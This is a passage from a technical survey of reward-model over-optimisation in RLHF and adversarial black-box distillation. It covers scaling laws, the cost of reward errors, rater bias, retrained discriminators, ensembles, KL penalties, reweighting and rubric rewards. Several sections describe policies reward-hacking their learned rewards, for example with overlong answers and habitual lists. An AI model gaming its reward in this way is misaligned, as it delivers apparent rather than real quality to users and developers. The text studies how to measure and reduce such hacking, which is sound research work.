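To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many thousands of texts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by letting one reward model, the "gold" model, define true quality. Its preferences served as labels for training other reward models, the proxies, and the policy was optimised only against a proxy. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

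$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ take different values for the two methods. Both curves rise at first and later fall, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$ the peak comes at $d = a/2b$. At twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has disappeared.

Best-of-$n$ moves the policy only a short way. Its KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 for 64 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning can move it much further, and Eisenstein and colleagues saw the clearest declines there.

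A KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise its gold score. In these experiments, the penalty did little more than stopping training earlier would have done. Larger policies performed better overall but over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true qualities of the possible texts are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and each text is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. If the policy learns about quality only from $M$ comparisons and moves by a KL divergence of at most $K$, its gain in true quality is at most

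$$\tau \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second limit comes from the number of relevant texts in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ texts, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\tau\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(2pM)$, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the maximum gain, but it still gives the policy more room to exploit errors. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 21%.

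The assumption of independent qualities is unrealistic, since a network can apply what it learns from one text to similar ones. The rule still explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It gives little reassurance for authorship labels, because the theorem assumes labels that reflect true quality. Human references and policy samples are easy to pair, so $M$ can be very large, but more pairs improve the estimate of who wrote a text rather than of how good it is.

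### What an error in the reward costs

The KL-penalised optimum makes it possible to calculate the damage from a given error. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $r$ the learned one, and $g = r - r^*$ the error. Write $\pi_{r^*}$ and $\pi_r$ for the optimal policies under each. Since both reweight the same starting policy,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{r^*}(y \mid x)\; e^{g(x, y)/\beta}$$

so optimising the wrong reward is the same as starting from the right policy and reweighting it by the exponential of the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss in true reward, which one can write as

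$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r^*] = -\,\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{r^*}}\big(r^*,\, e^{g/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

The loss is large when the overrated texts are bad. An offset that is the same for every text cancels out.

Suppose a starting policy writes a bad text once in a thousand times and an acceptable text otherwise. The acceptable text has a true reward of 0, and the preference model scores it correctly. The bad text has a true reward of −5, but the preference model gives it 5. The training pairs might well contain too few such texts to correct the error.

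| $\beta$ | Share of bad texts after training | Loss in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 4.78 |

Reducing $\beta$ from 2 to 0.5 makes the loss 80 times as large. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with $1/\beta$. In this example, the growth is exponential only while the bad text is rare, because the loss can't exceed 5. A developer who checks a few dozen samples at $\beta = 2$ might not see any bad text, but at $\beta = 0.5$ almost all of the samples would be bad.

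A reward's error can be arbitrarily large even when its Bradley–Terry loss is as low as possible. Some of that error comes from the offset, which is harmless. But when all the labels agree, the margins keep growing, and this is not harmless because it changes the relative weights of the texts.

A second result in the same paper bounds the loss by the product of three quantities: the typical size of the error under the starting policy, the standard deviation of the true reward, and a constant of at most $e^{2R/\beta}/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute score that either reward gives. At $\beta = 1$, if all scores lie between −2 and 2, the constant is at most 55. Adding 6 to every learned score raises this limit to nearly 9 million. The actual loss is the same in both cases, so centering the scores tightens the bound but doesn't improve the policy.

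### Habit and considered judgement

So far, the true reward has been something that accurate comparisons would reveal. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* questions this for human raters, who have limited time and tend to notice what is easy to check. In its model, the log-odds that a rater prefers text $i$ to text $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + k_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)$$

where $R$ is the value the rater would assign after careful thought, $k_{ij}$ measures how much attention the rater gives to the comparison, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a habitual leaning towards one of the texts. An even split of votes can therefore mean that two texts are equally good, or that the difference between them is large but hard to see.

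Now suppose that attention is the same for all pairs and that the leaning comes from a liking for familiar formats, with strength $b_i$ for text $i$. Then $\eta_{ij} = b_i - b_j$, and the scores $r_i = k R_i + b_i$ fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For example, suppose text A is better than text B by 1 point, $k = 0.5$, and B's format is more familiar by 1 point. B then scores half a point higher, and raters choose it 62% of the time. The choices contain no cycles or other inconsistencies from which a developer might detect the problem. More comparisons only make the estimate of the wrong ranking more precise, and a policy trained on it learns to use the familiar format.

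For authorship labels, too, the exact fit of the ideal score is no evidence that it measures quality.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when raters have no habitual leaning. In one of the paper's examples, text A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. The majority picks the better text in every comparison. But no set of scores can match all three percentages, and the best-fitting scores put B above A because B beats C by such a wide margin. Best-of-$n$ would then pick B, although most raters preferred A to B.

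## What reduces the exploitation?

A preference model learns only from the texts in its training pairs, and reinforcement learning soon produces texts unlike any of them. One remedy is for the developer to keep sampling from the current policy, pair the new samples with the references, and update the preference model before the policy has changed much. Annotated preferences would require new judgements from raters in every round, but authorship labels do not, because the developer knows which texts the policy generated. The old references can also be reused.

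### Retraining on fresh samples

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues, November 2025) introduces a method of this kind, generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Here the student is the policy, and the preferred texts come from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, rather than from people. The preference model, which the paper calls a discriminator, starts as a copy of the student with a scoring layer added.

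Training starts with one pass through the data, in which the student learns from the teacher's answers by ordinary fine-tuning and the discriminator learns to distinguish those answers from the student's. The two models are then updated alternately. For each prompt, the student generates eight answers, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO uses the scores to update the student. The Bradley–Terry loss then updates the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above each of the eight.

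To test whether updating the discriminator mattered, Ye and colleagues also trained one on a fixed student's answers, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with overly long answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With the co-trained discriminator, Ye and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

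The ideal authorship score shows why a retrained discriminator is harder to exploit than a frozen one. Suppose the teacher uses a list in 20% of its answers and the student in 10%. The ideal discriminator then gives lists an advantage of $\log(0.2/0.1) - \log(0.8/0.9) = 0.81$. A frozen discriminator keeps giving lists that advantage even when every student answer contains one. If the discriminator is retrained, the advantage falls to zero when the student reaches 20%. At 40% it is −0.98, so the student is rewarded for using fewer lists.

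More generally, write $p$ for the teacher's distribution, $\pi$ for the current student and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the student at the start. The ideal score of a retrained discriminator, leaving out the offset, is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right is the score of a discriminator frozen at the start. The second, averaged over the student's own texts, is the KL penalty with a coefficient of 1. Ideal retraining therefore has the same effect as adding 1 to $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the student would use lists in 99.7% of its answers with a frozen discriminator and 18.8% with a retrained one. A small $\beta$ exaggerates every difference between the two models if the discriminator is frozen, but brings the student closer to the teacher if it is retrained.

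Real training falls short of this ideal. On the main test set, the average response from the co-trained student with 3 billion parameters grew from 339 tokens before distillation to 438 after, and the average from the one with 14 billion grew from 322 to 439. Ye and colleagues chose which version of each student to evaluate partly by length, accepting only those within a certain range, so the published averages may understate the increase.

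The choice of loss mattered too. GPT-4o scored the students' answers against its own reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. Students trained against a discriminator that used the Bradley–Terry loss beat plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers by 1.4 points on the main test set and 1.7 on the others, compared with only 0.4 and 0.2 for cross-entropy. One possible reason is that cross-entropy also requires the discriminator to learn the right zero point for each prompt, which GRPO then discards.

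GAD needs a second network, the discriminator, that is about as large as the student, and the two have to stay in balance. When Ye and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test set, slightly below the 49.2 it reached with fine-tuning alone. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

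Retraining corrects the reward's errors about who wrote a text, but the policy is still trained to match the distribution of the references. If people misspell a name in 2% of their texts, a retrained reward pushes the policy towards misspelling it in 2% of its own. This is much better than misspelling it every time, but it still doesn't improve quality.

### Keeping some old samples

Retraining the discriminator only on the latest samples can make it forget a mistake the student has not made recently, because that mistake no longer appears in the training data. The student can then return to the mistake without losing reward. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* by storing 4,096 recent comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's answer and a past student's answer. Half of each discriminator batch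 comes from this pool. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator trains on no more examples than in GAD. The student's updates still use only fresh answers.

The pool changes the ideal reward. If $h$ is the distribution of the stored student answers and $\rho$ the share of the batch they fill, the score becomes

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{(1 - \rho)\,\pi(y \mid x) + \rho\, h(y \mid x)}$$

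plus the usual offset. In an example from the paper, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. Trained on fresh samples alone, the ideal discriminator puts A ahead by $\log 16 = 2.77$. If recent students gave each answer half the time and $\rho = 0.5$, the lead shrinks to 2.01, so one unusual batch of answers has less influence on the reward.

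The pool also biases the reward. Suppose the student now matches the teacher exactly, with 80% A, while the pool still holds equal numbers of A and B. The reward should be the same for both, but it is 0.77 higher for A, which pushes the student to produce A more often than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool reduces the reward's overall error if it lowers the variance by more than the square of this bias. They assume that this condition holds and don't measure it during training. The bias is probably small in their setting, since the pool reaches back only 16 steps in an adversarial phase of 748. But the discriminator can still forget a mistake that has been absent for more than 16 steps.

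The comparison with GAD used two students, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Averaged over four test sets, scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher with the pool than with GAD, depending on the student and on which of three language models acted as judge. The pool scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these comparisons are far from independent because they share prompts and reference answers.

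In the one run reported in detail, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh pairs also fluctuated less. Its standard deviation over time fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and the accuracy dropped below chance once instead of six times. With either method, the discriminator could tell the student from the teacher about 90% of the time on average, so the student remained far from the point at which the reward would vanish.

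### Flat scores within a group

A discriminator with 90% accuracy may still be a poor reward for GRPO, which compares the student's answers only with one another. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that the Bradley–Terry loss does little to train the discriminator to tell those answers apart. For a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers have the same score.

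If the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If the student answers score 1 and −1 instead, the average loss rises to 0.181. The loss curve is convex, so the smaller margin raises the loss more than the larger one lowers it.

This is consistent with the ideal score, which varies among the student's answers because texts like the better ones also appear among the teacher's, where the loss raises their scores. This effect weakens when the discriminator can separate the two sources almost perfectly. Score centering doesn't solve the problem, since both of the penalties described earlier shrink these differences in score.

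When the scores in a group are nearly equal, GRPO's division by their standard deviation magnifies any noise in them. Cui and colleagues measured how often groups had nearly equal scores in a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student. The group's standard deviation was below 15% of the overall standard deviation for that step in about 8.5% of groups, and below 25% of it in about 15% of groups. These shares hardly changed over 1,500 steps.

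Their remedy has two parts. The first adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. With the $N$ scores of a group in ascending order, $r_{(1)} \le \ldots \le r_{(N)}$, and with $\bar r$ as their mean, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big( r_{(j)} - \bar r - q_j \big)^2$$

where the $q_j$ are evenly spaced quantiles of a standard normal distribution. It pulls the scores into a bell shape with a standard deviation near 1 and, because it subtracts the group's mean, leaves the offset alone. The second part acts on the reward. It standardises the scores, raises their absolute values to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs, and standardises again, so that clear leads become larger relative to small ones.

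With both parts, at most 1.9% of groups fell below either threshold, and each of those groups consisted of eight identical answers. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter student's score on the main test set after one or two passes of adversarial training, with a language model as judge.

| | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 |
| With the penalty only | 47.52 | 49.60 |
| With the power transformation only | 48.88 | 48.95 |
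| With both | 50.19 | 50.27 |

The extra computation took 0.04 seconds of a 62-second step. For a 1-billion-parameter student, sampling more answers helped much less than the two-part remedy. Doubling the number of answers per prompt raised GAD's score from 42.57 to 42.71, below the 43.04 of plain fine-tuning. The two-part remedy reached 44.68 with the original number of answers per prompt.

Forcing scores apart carries a risk, because the penalty will spread out eight answers even if they are about equally good, in whatever order the discriminator happened to put them. Cui and colleagues show that the resulting order is more stable. With 10% noise added, the top answer stayed on top in 91% of groups, compared with 80% for GAD. But a stable order can be wrong. If the discriminator prefers lists for no good reason, the student will learn to write lists sooner from larger gaps. The higher scores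 suggest that the order was usually informative in these experiments.

### Ensembles

Retraining requires new labelled pairs throughout training. A developer with a fixed set of preferences can instead train several preference models on it and combine their scores, hoping the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five from the reward models described earlier. Some ensembles combined models with different pretraining seeds, which control the network's initial weights and the sample of text it first learned from. Others combined models that shared one pretrained network and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning on the preferences.

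They tested the ensembles with best-of-$n$ on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy.

| Scores used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mean of five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |
| Mean of five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| A single model, on average | 85.3% |

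A separate language model, not trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, gave the same ranking on this task. On chat answers, it also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant. The simple mean did about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation, and unlike them it does not require the models' scores to share a zero point.

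Models that share a pretrained network make similar mistakes. When one model gave a text the highest score out of several, others built on the same network also scored that text too high, while models with different pretraining scored it clearly lower. In reinforcement learning, the decline in quality described earlier was most common with single models and rarest with ensembles of models that had different pretraining. These ensembles need more compute, because the developer has to pretrain a network five times and then run five models on every text.

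The ensembles also did not eliminate the main hacks, including the lists and overlong summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among the members is a good warning sign near the boundary between preferred and dispreferred texts, but a poor one far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They treat each reward model as a random draw from the models that the same training procedure could produce, and define $\bar r$ as the average score over all such models. As an ensemble of $n$ models grows, the true quality of a policy trained on its mean score approaches that of a policy trained on $\bar r$, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A large enough ensemble eliminates reward hacking if $\bar r$ is the true reward. But any bias that all the models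 share is also in $\bar r$, so adding models does not remove it.

The two kinds of error behave differently. Suppose every model overrates a certain bad text by 3 points, and each adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the text's weight by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the error. The table gives the average of this factor for each source of error.

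| Source of error | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error, one model | 7.4 | 2,981 |
| Independent error, mean of five models | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Shared error, any number of models | 20 | 403 |

An ensemble of five preference models removes most of the damage from independent errors, but even a thousand models would not reduce the error they share. Shared errors are likely to be large when the models are trained on the same human references and policy samples. If the references end mid-sentence and the samples don't, every model will learn to reward texts that end mid-sentence, whatever its random seed.

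### The KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit the reward's errors, but it doesn't correct them. Its effect can be large, as the earlier example of an overrated text showed. However, the penalty limits good changes just as much, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy should move away from its starting point wherever the reward is reliable. They found that ensembles gave more reward at the same divergence, so the two methods complement each other.

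The penalty also relies on the preference model being accurate near the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this accuracy is doubtful when the comparisons contain texts from other sources, as they usually do. Pairs of human references and policy samples have an advantage here because half of the texts come from the starting policy.

Ye and colleagues tested a frozen discriminator with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. The ideal authorship score leads to the reference distribution at $\beta = 1$, and smaller values overshoot it. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable because GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, but the penalty was clearly very weak. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen discriminator fails under a very weak penalty. They report no run with a frozen discriminator and a strong penalty, which would have been a fairer test of retraining.

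The right coefficient $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores, which in turn depends on how long the preference model trained. Developers therefore can't rely on the theory and set $\beta = 1$. In practice, they have to try several values and read the results.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Neither an ensemble nor a KL penalty removes a surface cue, such as length, that all the models have learned from the same data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues tried to remove such cues by reweighting the training pairs. They started from the 9-billion-parameter reward model described earlier, which did badly on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the richer style.

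Their method first estimates what each pair contributes to this bias. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained network, all close to its final weights. If a training pair's loss tends to fall in the same versions in which the loss on the benchmark's hard pairs falls, then giving that training pair more weight should help on hard pairs. In symbols, the effect of training pair $j$ on benchmark loss $\phi_i$ is

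$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\text{Cov}\big( \phi_i,\; \ell_j - L \big)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled networks. A negative value means that more weight on pair $j$ would lower benchmark loss $i$. Wang and colleagues then solved for the smallest change in the 74,508 weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, and trained a new model with those weights. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the labels.

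Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. As with the batch-wise centering penalty described earlier, the model relied less on style without judging content any better. Most of the gain on hard pairs came from chat and mathematics, and the gain on code was only 0.3 points.

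The new weights also lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs because the longer text won, even though it was the better response. Setting their weights back to 1 removed about two-thirds of the drop and kept the gain on hard pairs.

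Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, and each set of weights requires a new training run. Weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model helped other models to some extent, improving accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points for a smaller model of the same family and 13.6 for a larger one, but only 2.8 for a Llama model. The method also needs a benchmark that separates the cue from quality. The study used the same benchmark to set the target and measure the result. These figures are all reward-model accuracies, so it is still unknown how much better a policy trained on those models would write.

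The earlier example of truncated text shows what reweighting would involve for authorship labels. There, 90% of references and 30% of samples break off mid-sentence, so the reference alone breaks off in 63% of pairs and the sample alone in 3%. When only one text breaks off, the odds are therefore 21 to 1 that it is the human one, which is the advantage of 3.04 points calculated before. Giving the rarer pairs 21 times the weight would cancel this advantage, but 3% of the data would then count as much as 63%, and the model would learn from far fewer effective examples. If no reference ended properly, there would be no rarer pairs to reweight. For a trace this obvious, cutting the samples in the same way as the references is easier and avoids these problems.

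### Rubrics in place of a learned score

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, such as "factorises the expression correctly", each with a weight. It judges a text by what it does rather than by who wrote it. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics in the same setting as GAD, where the teacher supplies only text.

For each prompt, the teacher model reads four of its own answers and eight of the student's, and writes between four and twelve criteria that capture what the student's answers lack. It then checks each student answer against each criterion, without seeing the teacher's answers or being told who wrote the text. With weight $w_k$ for criterion $k$, and $v_k = 1$ if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

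$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In one example, an equation has no solution. One student answer factorises the expression correctly but misses part of the proof, and another invents a derivation and guesses a number. The first meets criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.77, and the second meets criteria worth 5, for a reward of 0.23. A judge that gave each answer a single score rated the first 0.70 and the second 0.55, perhaps scoring the second higher because its invented derivation looked tidy.

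The rubrics did far better than GAD on competition mathematics. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, a student of 4 billion parameters started at 24.2% on the AIME24 problems. GAD raised this to 27.5% and the rubrics to 65.0%. The student still reached 62.5% when the teacher gave each answer a single score without rubrics, so most of the gain over GAD came from having a capable model judge the answers instead of a small network that had learned to recognise their author.

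Hong and colleagues also compared the rubric reward with another measure of resemblance to the teacher, the probability that the teacher model assigns to an answer. They used a smaller, open teacher because GPT-5.2's probabilities aren't available. The rubric reward was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 90% of the time. The teacher's probability was higher for the correct answer only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

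The rubric method addresses the use of authorship as a stand-in for quality, an error that retraining and ensembles leave in place. It needs a model good enough to write and apply the criteria, and up to 96 verdicts per prompt at every step. Training can still be quick. With the open teacher, the rubric method took 5.5 hours to reach an accuracy that a method based on the teacher's token probabilities reached in 34.4 hours.

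It is much less certain that rubrics would work as well for prose, because most of the gains were in mathematics, which has right answers. On HealthBench, which scores free-form medical answers, the student trained with rubrics scored 84.9, compared with 83.6 for GAD and 83.3 before training. A policy can also exploit a language model that acts as judge, as the earlier experiment with simulated dialogue showed. Rubrics at least leave a written record of which criteria earned the reward, so a developer who notices the policy writing oddly can look up the criterion responsible.
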